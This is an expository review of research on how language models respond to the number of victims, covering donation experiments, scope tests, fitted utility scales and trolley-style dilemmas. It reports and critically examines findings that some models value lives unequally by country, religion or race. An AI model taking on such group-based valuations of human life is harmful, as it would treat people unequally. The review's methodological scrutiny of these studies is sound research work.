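When people see a single sick child next to a larger group, most choose the group. The fourth experiment gave models a similar comparison. Some prompts described only one child, Rokia, some described only the wider food crisis, and others asked the model to divide $5 between Rokia, a general fund for the millions affected and itself.

When the prompts were separate, Rokia received $2.94 and the statistical victims $2.78. In the shared prompt, she received $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and the models kept the rest. Rokia's lead thus grew from 16 cents to $1.19, and her share of everything donated rose from about half to about two thirds. This suggests that joint evaluation strengthens the identifiable victim effect. Raiyan concludes that it weakens the effect, because the average gift in the combined condition, given as $2.85, lies between the two separate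 averages.

Hsee and colleagues would expect a comparison to help when people can't tell whether a number is large. But Rokia and the fund differ in more than the number of people they represent. Rokia is a particular girl whose life the gift will change "for the better", while the fund is a pool of money. The prompt also gives no indication that a dollar to the fund helps more people than a dollar to Rokia. Presenting cases side by side can also introduce new biases. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) found that 14 models favoured ethnic minority claimants when rating aid requests one at a time but penalised some groups when ranking the requests together.

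### Telling a model how to think

The sixth experiment added an instruction to reason in a particular way before answering. The table gives the average gifts over 8,238 answers.

| Instruction | One described child | Statistical group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 |
| Think step by step about the situation and the gift's impact | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 |
| Think about how the victims feel | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 |
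| Think about lives saved per dollar | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning more than doubled the child's advantage, while the utilitarian instruction about lives saved per dollar removed it. Raiyan suggests that a model thinking step by step writes a series of sympathetic sentences, each making the next more sympathetic. Checking this would require reading the reasoning, which Raiyan leaves to future work.

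The prompts give reason to doubt that explanation. The required format again put the donation first and the model's reasons last, so a model that followed it strictly named a sum before writing any reasoning that could build up sympathy. The step-by-step instruction also asked the model to consider "how many people could be helped" and the most effective use of charitable dollars. That made it similar to the utilitarian instruction, but the two had opposite effects on the gap. The difference looks more like sensitivity to wording than a general effect of deliberation.

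The utilitarian instruction made models give about as much to a group as to a child, mainly by raising the gift to the group by 40 cents. None of these prompts varied the size of the group, so it is unknown whether the instruction would also make models give more to three million people than to a thousand.

Other instructions closed less of the gap. In the second experiment, models read a short explanation of the identifiable victim effect before they decided. The explanation left gifts to a described child unchanged and cut gifts to statistical victims by 18 cents, even though the models could correctly describe the effect in about 94% of cases. In the third, models read a passage saying that favouring single victims is irrational and that money should go where it does the most good. This raised gifts overall but left most of the gap.

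The fifth experiment began with warm-up exercises unrelated to charity. Models that first described their feelings about babies and kittens in one word gave $3.35 to a described child, while those that first solved arithmetic problems gave $2.84. This 51-cent difference is more than half the drop in donations between one child and three million, so an irrelevant exercise at the start of the prompt can change giving by a similar amount to an increase in the number of victims.

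### Which models favour the single victim

The first experiment compared donations to a described child with donations to statistical victims. On average, models gave the child $4.06 and the statistical victims $3.79. Eight of the 16 models gave significantly more to the child, and two gave significantly more to the statistical victims. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash and the instruction-tuned LLaMA 3 8B gave the full $5 every time.

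Raiyan sorts the models into types, including "hyper-empathic" ones that favour the child and "rationally inverted" ones, such as GPT-5.2 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, that favour the larger group. But some models change type with the temperature setting.

| Model | Temperature 0: child / group | Temperature 0.7: child / group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $3.80 / $4.20 | $5.00 / $2.80 |
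| GPT-5.2 | $4.20 / $3.80 | $3.00 / $4.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.80 / $3.00 | $3.00 / $3.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 / $2.80 | $2.80 / $3.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 / $4.60 | $5.00 / $4.00 |

GPT-5.2 favoured the child at the lower temperature and the group at the higher one, and GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse, so it is hard to say which attitude either model has. GPT-OSS-120B's result also counts against the idea that reasoning models favour large groups, because OpenAI released it as a reasoning model and it has one of the strongest preferences for the child at the higher temperature.

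Nearly every average in this breakdown is a multiple of 20 cents. At a temperature of 0.7, most averages should come from 50 whole-dollar answers, which would rarely produce such round figures for so many models if the answers varied freely. Most likely, each prompt had about five versions, and a model gave the same answer each time it saw the same version. If so, each average rests on about five distinct answers, and a 20-cent gap means that the answer to one version differed by a dollar. Gaps of a dollar or two are still informative, but many of the smaller differences between models may not be.

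Raiyan argues that instruction tuning amplifies the identifiable victim effect, because the effect size for LLaMA 3 70B was 0.47 before tuning and 1.38 after. The effect size is the child's advantage in dollars divided by the standard deviation of the answers. That advantage was $0.86 before tuning and $0.99 after, so most of the increase in effect size comes from the tuned model's answers varying less.

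The effect of tuning could be larger or smaller than those figures imply. The tuned version gave the child the full $5 every time, so the gap might have been wider if the maximum had been higher. But tuning made the model more generous to everyone, and the child's gift went from 38% larger than the group's before tuning to 25% larger after. Meta's two versions also differ in how reliably they follow format instructions, and perhaps in their data. Results from the smaller LLaMA 3 8B don't resolve this uncertainty, because its base version often failed to answer in the required format and its tuned version always gave the full $5.

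### Near and distant victims

The tenth experiment varied the victims' location between the Appalachian region of the United States, Moldova and Mali. An American girl called Emily received $4.08 on average and Rokia received $3.80. Much of that difference came from GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to near victims and $2.76 to far ones. Several other models gave $5 wherever the child lived.

For statistical victims, the donation fell only from $2.88 in Appalachia to $2.80 in Mali. But the prompts also varied the number of victims, which was 50,000 seriously ill children in Appalachia, 30,000 in Moldova and 500,000 in Mali and its neighbours. A model could have produced this small difference by giving less to distant people and more to larger groups, or by ignoring both distance and number. The clearest result is that described children received about a dollar more than statistical victims in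 all three places, which is far larger than the difference between places.

### Sums of money, alone and in a list

Raiyan's donation scale has only six possible answers, and the sizes of all its outcomes are open to dispute. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, used a finer scale and a much simpler quantity, money. In their prompts, the model might win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a game, and it rates how it would feel about a given result from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The experiment isolates the effect of seeing other amounts for comparison, but it doesn't involve lives, and a rating of the model's own supposed feelings is not a moral verdict.

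Marks and Vollberg fitted a power function to the ratings, with an exponent that works like b. When the sum becomes ten times larger, the rating is multiplied by 10 to the power of the exponent, which is about 1.6 for an exponent of 0.2 and about 9 for an exponent of 0.95. When nine instruction-tuned models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. Two of the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5-nano, also rated the sums with their earlier ratings in view, and then with all the sums in a single list.

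| How the model saw the sums | Models | Exponent | Effect of a tenfold larger sum on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one alone | 9 | 0.01–0.37 | 1.02–2.3 times higher |
| One at a time, with earlier ratings in view | 2 | 0.34–0.56 | 2.2–3.6 times higher |
| All in one list | 2 | 0.87–0.98 | 7.4–9.5 times higher |

On the fitted curves for Kimi K2.5, a win of £1 rates about 18 and a win of £10 about 29 when each is presented alone. In the list, they rate about 5 and 42. The model therefore treats £10 as either 1.6 or 9 times as good as £1, depending on what else is in the prompt. This happens although the list came with an instruction to treat every item as an independent scenario.

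Some of the flatness may come from the limits of the scale. GPT-4o-mini rated a win of £1 at about 48 out of 50, which left almost no room to rate £10 higher, and Marks and Vollberg did not repeat the experiment with a wider scale. But the exponents rose when models could see their earlier ratings, even though the scale was the same, so the scale cannot explain the whole difference.

The nearly proportional ratings in the list also have more than one possible explanation. Kimi K2.5's fitted rating for the largest win, £12, is almost exactly 50, so the model may have spread its ratings to fill the scale. GPT-5-nano's ratings were even closer to proportional, but its fitted rating for £12 is only about 18, so it didn't fill the scale. It may have used a simple rule, such as one and a half points per pound. Kahneman's objection to surveys that ask one person about several amounts also applies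 here, since a model can recognize that identical ratings would look careless.

Even so, models that gave nearly flat ratings did take the amounts into account. Marks and Vollberg also had them choose between a gamble and a sure sum. GPT-5-nano, whose exponents for single ratings were 0.16 and 0.17, took the gamble 99.9% of the time when it was worth more on average than the sure sum and 0.2% of the time when it was worth less, which it could hardly have done without comparing the amounts accurately.

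The two models gave similar results when Marks and Vollberg replaced the game with percentage changes in a share price. The exponents were 0.26–0.43 for single ratings, 0.52–0.68 when earlier ratings were visible and 0.98–0.99 in a list. In an earlier dataset with slightly different prompts, a base model, LLaMA 3.1 405B, had an exponent of about 0.07 for single ratings, so instruction tuning is probably not what makes single ratings flat.

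The contrast between separate and joint judgments also appeared in an informal 2023 test of GPT-3.5. *Does Chat-GPT display ‘Scope Insensitivity’?* reports that the model recommended spending the same share of a company's revenue on any problem that affected more than 25% of the workforce, but that its answers became sensitive to scale when all the questions were in one chat.

### A region 25 times larger

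Donations of up to $5 and ratings of up to 50 leave a model little room to respond to a large quantity. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) allowed more room by using an economists' survey of what American households would pay for cleaner rivers and lakes. The model advised a family of four with a stated income whether to vote for a policy that would cost between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. Because the model was advising rather than standing in for a survey respondent, they count it as a mistake to recommend paying less for a policy that delivers strictly more.

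One of the study's scope tests compares the family's local watershed with a region about 25 times larger that contains it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the region less than the watershed in five of eight comparisons. The two newest models in the study, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every comparison that could be scored. Claude Haiku 4.5 was insensitive to cost instead. It voted yes in all 600 of its first-round answers, even at $3,000 a year, so its votes could not be used to estimate what the policies were worth.

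A model could pass this test by assigning the region a value at least as high as the local watershed's. The table shows the estimated yearly values of a one-level improvement in water quality for a household earning $75,000, along with average values from the original survey of people.

| | Local watershed | One distant watershed | Whole region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 |
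| GPT-5.6 Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 |
| People | $316 | $165 | $300 |

Both models valued the region about 27% more than the local watershed, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.07. For stricter policies that set a minimum standard everywhere, Claude Sonnet 5's estimates were slightly but not significantly lower for the region than for the watershed. A family has good reason to care most about the water near its home, so it isn't reasonable to expect the value to rise 25-fold.

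However, distance does not fully explain the small increase. Claude Sonnet 5 valued the local watershed at $1,155 and a distant one of the same size at $462, a total of $1,617. It valued the whole region, which has about 25 times the area of the local watershed, at $1,463. GPT-5.6 Terra and people also valued the region at less than the two watersheds combined. For a family with an income of $75,000, having less money left after paying for one watershed would explain only part of this shortfall.

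## Paired choices between outcomes of different sizes

Paired choices avoid the upper limit that donation and rating scales put on a model's answer. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) combined thousands of such choices into a single scale of value and used it to estimate exchange rates between lives in different countries. It concluded that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. How that figure can be interpreted depends on how it was calculated.

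### From single choices to a scale

The method uses a main set of 500 short descriptions of outcomes, including receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Each prompt presents two outcomes as "observations about the state of the world", and the model must reply with only "A" or "B" to show which implied state it would prefer. It answers each question ten times with the outcomes in one order and ten times in the other. If it picks the fall in poverty in 19 of the 20 answers, the researchers record a preference of 95%.

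With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, and testing them all would take a lot of computation. The software therefore starts with some random pairs, fits a rough scale, and then focuses on pairs of outcomes that are close together on that scale and have appeared in few comparisons. According to the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Utility Engineering*, 8,965 pairs are enough.

A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, turns these percentages into a scale. It gives each outcome an average value, called its utility, and a spread. In each comparison, it assumes, the chooser's impression of an outcome varies randomly around the average, and the chooser picks whichever outcome seems better at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is then

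P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is an outcome's average, σ is its spread, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose two outcomes have averages of 1.0 and 0.5, and their combined spread (the square root in the formula) is 0.5. The chooser should pick the better one about 84% of the time. If the gap between the averages doubles, the figure rises to 98%. The software adjusts all the averages and spreads until the predicted percentages match the recorded ones as closely as possible.

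For GPT-4o, the finished scale correctly predicted the preferred outcome in 92.0% of pairs that the software had not used to build it. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced the model's answers with random ones, accuracy was 50.3%. GPT-4o's preferences were circular (x over y, y over z and z over x) in about 2.5% of the sets of three outcomes the researchers checked, compared with about a third for random answers.

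GPT-4o's choices were therefore mostly consistent with a single ranking. But many of the 500 outcomes are very different, which makes some choices easy to predict, such as preferring less poverty to a kayak. High accuracy over the whole set doesn't guarantee that the scale is accurate for similar outcomes, such as saving 60 people in one country or 60 in another.

### Fitting a curve to quantities

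To study numbers, Mazeika and colleagues used outcomes of the form "N units of X", where X might be people from one country, animals of one species, or years of good health for a particular person. They first estimated the utility of every outcome separately, so nothing forced 1,000 lives to score higher than 100. Then, for each X, they fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where ln is the natural logarithm, a sets how steeply utility rises with the number, and b sets the height of the curve. They report that it "often achieves a very good fit".

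The graph given as evidence plots GPT-4o's utilities for giving each of 13 recipients, including Joe Biden, Beyoncé, "a middle-class American" and an AI agent, between roughly 0.1 and 10 quality-adjusted life years. One quality-adjusted life year equals one year in full health. The points lie close to the fitted curves, which is good evidence that the formula describes the model's utilities for individuals' years of health over this hundredfold range. The graph doesn't show how well the formula describes its utilities for numbers of lives saved.

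Mazeika and colleagues also excluded any X whose fitted curve had a mean squared error above 0.05, or a typical error of about 0.22 on a scale from about −2 to 2. This makes sense because an exchange rate calculated from a poorly fitting curve would be misleading, but it also means that the published exchange rates cover only the goods that the formula fit well.

### What a logarithm implies

As with the logarithmic curve for the villages, every tenfold rise in the number of lives adds the same amount, here *a* ln 10 (about 2.3*a*). Going from 10 to 100 lives adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

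The same curve has striking consequences for gambles. Suppose a chooser can either save 100 people for certain or take a 50% chance of saving 10,000, and will save one person if the gamble fails. A chooser who maximises expected utility weights the utility of each result by its probability. Since ln 1 is zero, the gamble is worth

½(a ln 10,000 + b) + ½(a ln 1 + b) = a ln 100 + b

which is exactly the utility of saving 100 people. The chooser is indifferent, even though the gamble would save about 5,000 people on average. With even odds, the equivalent certain number is always the square root of the two possible results multiplied together.

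If the gamble could save 9,000 lives instead of 10,000, the chooser values it only as much as saving 95 people for certain, and so rejects it in favor of saving 100 for certain. Over a thousand such emergencies, always taking the certain option would save 100,000 people, while always gambling would save about 4.5 million. Someone might reasonably prefer the certain rescue in a single emergency, but that preference is much harder to defend as a policy for a thousand of them.

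The failed gamble has to save at least one person because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Taken literally, the formula implies that a chooser would save one person for certain rather than accept any gamble that might save nobody, even one almost certain to save millions. Any model is very unlikely to choose like this, so the curve can only be an approximation over the range of numbers tested.

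### Does each extra life count for less?

The distance between two outcomes on a Thurstonian scale comes from how reliably the model picks one over the other. The logarithmic fit may therefore mean that GPT-4o gives each additional life less weight, or that it chooses less reliably between large numbers for some other reason.

A chooser who values every life equally but perceives numbers with errors of around 30%, whatever their size, would confuse 1,000 lives with 1,300 about as often as 100 with 130. Since this chooser finds equal ratios equally easy to tell apart, the Thurstonian model would assign them equal distances, and the fitted curve would be logarithmic. Fechner derived his logarithmic law of sensation in a similar way, by treating every just-noticeable difference as an equal increase in sensation.

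Gambles can help distinguish these explanations. The imprecise chooser who values every life equally would usually take the 50% chance of saving 9,000 people, while a chooser with logarithmic utility would refuse it. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared the utility of each gamble with the average utility of its possible results. These utilities were closer in more capable models, which supports their view that the scale measures more than reliability, at least for the outcomes they tested. But their examples involve money and election results, so it is still a prediction that GPT-4o would turn down the gamble over 9,000 lives.

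### Calculating an exchange rate

An exchange rate comes from finding the points where two curves have the same height. If N lives in country X have the same utility as M lives in country Y, then

a_X ln N + b_X = a_Y ln M + b_Y

and solving for M gives

M = N^(a_X/a_Y) × e^((b_X − b_Y)/a_Y).

When the slopes are equal, the first term is N, so the exchange rate M/N is the same for any number of lives. Otherwise, the rate depends on the number of lives. In the following example, a_X is 1.0, a_Y is 0.8, and both values of b are zero.

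| Lives in X | Equally valued number of lives in Y | Lives in Y per life in X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 316 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 5,623 | 5.6 |

The chooser treats a single life in X as equal to a single life in Y, but prefers saving 1,000 people in X to saving 5,000 in Y. The rate also depends on which country the calculation starts from. It is 3.2 when starting with 100 lives in X and 2.5 when starting with 100 lives in Y. Mazeika and colleagues combine calculations in both directions into a single rate, which is easier to chart but hides this variation.

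A slight preference for one country can produce a large exchange rate when the chooser is scope-insensitive, meaning that it responds weakly to numbers. Suppose X's curve is 0.5 higher than Y's at every number, and the slopes are equal. With a slope of 1, the exchange rate is e^0.5, or about 1.6. With a slope of 0.2, it is e^2.5, or about 12. The preference between the countries is the same size in both cases, but it takes many more lives to make up for it in the second case because the chooser responds less to numbers.

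Some utilities reported in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) give a real example of a shallow slope. Saving 60 humans has a utility of 3.23, saving 60 giraffes 2.51 and saving one human 2.17. If utility rises logarithmically between the two human figures, the slope is about 0.26 and 60 giraffes are worth about 3.7 humans, or about 16 giraffes to one human. Multiplying the number of humans by 60 raised the utility by only 1.06, so an error of 0.1 in the giraffes' utility would change this exchange rate by nearly half.

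### Lives by country and religion

The countries in GPT-4o's results, from most to least valued, are Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. They note that the model may deny preferring one country's people over another's when asked directly.

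The country order runs roughly from poorer to richer. GPT-4o may have rated a rescue in a poor country as more valuable because the patient seemed less likely to get treatment elsewhere. Mazeika has said that the team added the words "who would otherwise die" to the prompts to rule out differences in healthcare, and that this had little effect on the results. Differences in healthcare also can't easily explain the gap between Christians and atheists.

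The pattern for religion may not hold for other models. GPT-4o ranked Christians last, but in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, saving 1,000 Christians has the highest utility of any religious group. The highest-valued countries in that paper, which include Kenya, Ethiopia and Yemen, fit the earlier pattern better.

In October 2025, the blogger Arctotherium applied a similar method to newer models in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, this time comparing people by race, sex and other categories. Only one model, a version of xAI's Grok 4, was roughly egalitarian across both race and sex, so unequal exchange rates were not unique to GPT-4o. But the rates also differed greatly between "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two terms for largely the same people, so at least part of what the method measures must be an effect of wording.

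The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* (2026) covers more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. Its researchers, some of whom worked on *Utility Engineering*, say it follows the same approach. But in the prompts about countries, they ask the model which country's growing influence it would welcome more, and which country it trusts more to be a force for good. These prompts don't include numbers of people, so the dashboard cannot show how current models trade lives in one country against lives in another.

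The dashboard also reports its results in a different unit, Elo ratings, in which a gap of 400 points means that the model's odds of choosing the higher-ranked country are ten to one. A model could have those odds for two countries it considers almost equally trustworthy if it nearly always picks the same one. Ten-to-one odds of choosing Norway over France, for instance, would not mean that the model values one Norwegian life as much as ten French lives.

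### Hearing news or making a trade

Critics of the life exchange rates have focused on the wording of the prompts. A typical option is that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness, with no mention of what happens to the people in the other option. The model might treat the two options as pieces of news and choose the one it prefers, instead of deciding which group lives.

The difference matters because news also carries information about the rest of the world. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so a report that a Nigerian has survived it is mostly good news. A report that an American has survived malaria also suggests that the disease may be spreading in the United States. A listener could be happier to hear the first report while valuing both lives equally.

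One critic reran the released code on GPT-4o with the original prompts and with a version in which each option also stated that the other group would die. The gaps were considerably smaller with the modified prompts.

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Deaths stated |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
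| Atheist lives per Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but all four rates moved towards 1. One Nigerian life was worth about 12 American lives under the original wording and about two when the deaths were stated. The wording therefore affected this rate more than any remaining preference between the countries did.

Mazeika replied that the prompts were meant to make models compare states of the world against an assumed starting point, and that a prompt that states the deaths describes different states, so utilities should change somewhat. He also argued that the malaria example doesn't apply, because people everywhere get terminal illnesses, and that the phrase "who would otherwise die" already implies a choice between the two groups. But if the choice was already clear, it is hard to see why stating the deaths made such a difference.

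The rewording may have reduced GPT-4o's preference between groups, or it may have made the model's choices depend more on the numbers. Every option in the new version states both how many people live and how many die, which makes the numbers easier to compare. If the slopes became steeper, the exchange rates would move closer to 1 even if the preference between groups stayed the same. Comparing the fitted slopes under the two wordings would help distinguish these explanations.

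Mazeika and colleagues had run their own tests of wording. They translated the prompts, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, relabeled the options, and placed the questions after long passages of software code. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the original ones, which shows that the overall ranking is stable. This doesn't contradict the critic's result, because large differences between outcomes can keep a correlation high even if the smaller differences between countries change a great deal, and because none of the altered prompts specified what would happen to the people in the option the model didn't choose.

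The NeurIPS version moves the exchange rates to an appendix and adds a section on limitations. There, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts don't set a common starting point, so a model that assumes cancer has already been cured might give little value to a cure. They say this mainly affects comparisons between models and that they found little distortion in practice. They still describe GPT-4o as willing to trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

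### When no option is neutral

The prompts also don't let a model answer that two outcomes are equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues more generally that survey-based tests of models' cultural values often lack systematic checks of whether the results come from the model or from the test's design. Adding a neutral option would be one such check, because a model that treats all lives as equal would no longer have to choose between them.

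Mazeika and colleagues argue that models forced to choose between two options can still express indifference, by giving the same letter whichever option comes first. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently chose the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns the repeated "A" into a 50% preference, which made the fitted scales considerably more accurate across many models. This is fairly strong evidence that order-dependent answers often reflect indifference.

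Averaging doesn't help when a model breaks ties by country rather than by position. A model might weigh two groups of equal size equally but always pick the poorer country because it has to choose, and the method would record this as a preference. This tie-break alone should produce only a small exchange rate, because the model would switch as soon as the other group was larger. A rate of ten to one would also require the model to ignore large differences in number, or the fitting procedure to exaggerate the preference. A neutral option would show how often GPT-4o treats the two outcomes as equal, although a model trained to avoid controversy might also choose it to evade the question.

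### Trades that the model never made

GPT-4o's exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life comes from two fitted curves, and the model may never have been asked to compare those particular numbers. It was probably asked about some trades near that rate, because the software favours pairs whose estimated utilities are close. But GPT-4o was only naming the state of the world it preferred, so its answers don't show that it would sacrifice ten Americans to save one Japanese person, although the phrase "willing to trade off" suggests this.

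The two-stage fitting adds some noise. The critic who reran the experiment found that the estimated utilities sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000, although a model asked to compare them directly would almost certainly choose the larger sum. Mazeika replied that such errors are normal with noisy data and mostly disappear when the software compares every pair. He also reported correlations above 90% between utilities from the smaller sample and those from all pairs. Errors of this size matter little when ranking 500 varied outcomes, but on a shallow curve they could noticeably change an exchange rate.

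A more direct test would give the model a task where its answer mattered, such as advising a government during a conflict, comparing charities that work in different countries, or setting safety standards for factories with workers of different nationalities. If GPT-4o consistently accepted ten times more risk for American workers than for other workers, the exchange rate would have predicted how the model makes important decisions.

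Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utility scale predicts more than choices between options labelled "A" and "B", but the scenarios are still hypothetical. Mazeika argues that what a language model says is effectively what it does, which is more convincing when people follow the model's advice than when it answers a questionnaire.

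*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether fitted utilities affect the quality of a model's work. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake compared work linked to high-utility and low-utility outcomes, including lives saved in different countries. In 8,400 comparisons, the outcomes that models supposedly preferred did not reliably lead to better work, and more than half of the comparisons were ties. The gaps in utility were large, averaging 2.18, so the test included outcomes that the models clearly ranked differently.

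This result is evidence that the utilities do not determine everything a model does. It is weaker evidence about how a model would choose between lives, because a conscientious worker might put the same effort into every task and still prefer some outcomes to others.

Letting models reason before answering could make a larger difference. *Utility Engineering* required them to reply with a single letter, and the dashboard's researchers turned off extended reasoning but asked for a brief explanation before each choice. Mazeika said in 2025 that letting models reason first brought the exchange rates much closer to 1, and that the team would soon add these results to the paper. The NeurIPS version doesn't include them, so no published figures show which models this applies to or how close to 1 the rates came. Reasoning also doesn't always make a model more impartial. In Raiyan's donation experiments,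 an instruction to think step by step widened the gap between one described child and a larger group.

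## Dilemmas in which harming a few saves more

In a sacrificial dilemma, saving the larger group requires harming the smaller one, unlike in the paired choices about lives. The answer therefore depends on how much weight the model gives to each life and to a rule against causing harm.

Dilemmas in which harming a few saves more test whether the number of lives saved outweighs a rule against killing. They reveal little about how much weight someone gives to each life apart from that rule. Suppose Anna values all lives equally but considers killing someone as bad as ten extra deaths. She would kill one person to save fifty, but not to save five. Ben has no rule against killing and gives each additional life very little weight. He would kill one person to save two, because he considers saving two slightly better than saving one. Anna responds far more strongly to numbers than Ben does, but she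 looks less sensitive to them in a dilemma with five lives against one.

### The lever, the footbridge and the car

The best-known sacrificial dilemma goes back to a 1967 essay by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge into its path. Many people would pull the lever but wouldn't push the person.

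*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (Neuman, Coleman and Shah, 2025) tested eight models on both versions of the trolley problem. Six would pull the lever but refused to push the person. Gemini 2.5 Pro would do both, and Mistral Medium 3.1 declined to choose in either case. Both versions trade one life for five, so the six models that changed their answer must have been responding to how the one person dies. For example, GPT-5 objected to direct intentional killing, and Claude Opus 4.1 to using a person as an instrument. But the models also recognised these famous dilemmas, so their answers may partly repeat those in textbooks.

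The Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, adapts the trolley problem to self-driving cars. A car's brakes have failed, and it must hit one of two groups, which differ in features such as age, species and size. According to *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), 2.3 million people in 233 countries made 39.61 million choices.

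Researchers summarise such choices with the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which measures how much one feature changes a group's chance of survival, averaged over the other features. For group size, it is the probability of sparing the larger group minus the probability of sparing the smaller one. Since the car always spares exactly one group, an effect of 0.5 means that the larger group survives about 75% of the time and the smaller group 25%. An effect of 0 would mean that size makes no difference, and 1 that the larger group always survives. Among 130 countries, Japan had the weakest preference for the larger group, at 0.374, but people there still spared it about 69% of the time.

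The rule against harm matters less here than in the footbridge case, because the car will kill someone whatever the chooser does. In some versions, the rule has almost no role. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models in 107 languages. They noticed that models reacted to the word "swerving", so they listed the two groups and had each model complete a sentence about which one the car should save. This is close to an ordinary paired choice, so a model could save the larger group every time and still refuse to push anyone off a bridge.

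### From one life to five

In Moral Machine tests, most models favour the larger group. Kazuhiro Takemoto's *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), an early version, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 and estimated a separate effect for each additional character. In a larger follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), many models had an effect above 0.5 for the number of characters, which means they spared the larger group at least three times as often as the smaller one.

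Some models choose much more uniformly than people do. Jin and colleagues found that GPT-4o Mini tended towards all-or-nothing preferences on questions that divide people. If a model always saves the larger group, its effect is 1 whether the groups are five against one or five against four. We can then infer that the model distinguishes the larger group from the smaller one, but not how much the size of the difference affects its preference.

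Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. The models had between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Takemoto estimated nine effects on each model's choices, including the effect of the number of characters, and measured how far these effects together were from the human average. This distance fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models with extended reasoning were closer to people, especially when the models were small.

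These results don't show that larger models respond more strongly to numbers. A model that always saved the larger group would be further from the human average than one that did so 75% of the time. The distance from the human average also combines nine features, so a model could become more human-like on age and gender but less human-like on numbers. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, a similar overall distance correlated at 0.87 with models' preferences about gender, but at no more than 0.45 with those about the number of lives.

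Keeping five people on the main track and changing how many are on the side track tests the effect of numbers more directly. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) took 27 scenarios from the online game Absurd Trolley Problems, which also records its players' votes. When pulling the lever would kill one person to save five, 73% of 15.3 million votes were for pulling it. When it would kill four to save five, 68% of 14.6 million votes were for pulling it. Support fell by only five points, although the net number of lives saved fell from four to one. In another scenario, where the player was the one who would die, support dropped to 38%.

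The small drop between one victim and four may partly reflect the order of the cases. Players reach the case with four victims immediately after the case with one, so someone who has just pulled the lever may pull it again to be consistent. The drop might have been larger if separate groups of players had judged each case.

Every model that Ding and colleagues tested chose to pull the lever in both cases. Each gave a single yes or no, so the answers can't show whether any model was less certain about killing four people to save five. But they all chose to pull it even for a net gain of one life, so any rule against doing so had little weight.

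Telling models to follow a rule-based ethics didn't change this willingness much. Across all 27 scenarios, many of which don't set one number of lives against another, models intervened 66% of the time by default and 63% of the time when the prompt told them to be guided by deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. A utilitarian prompt raised the rate to 82%. Under the deontological prompt, the explanation contradicted the answer in 14% of cases, compared with 8% by default. Some models apparently used the language of rules but kept the same verdict.

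### Reasons that change with the numbers

Models' stated reasons may be a poor guide to how they treat numbers if they give rule-based reasons for a verdict that saves more people. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) examined the reasons models gave for their verdicts in 640 variations of the self-driving car dilemma. Each group had between one and five members, who differed in gender, age, social status or fitness. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight types, such as saving the most lives, counted as outcome-based, and the other eight, such as treating everyone equally or picking at random, as rule-based.

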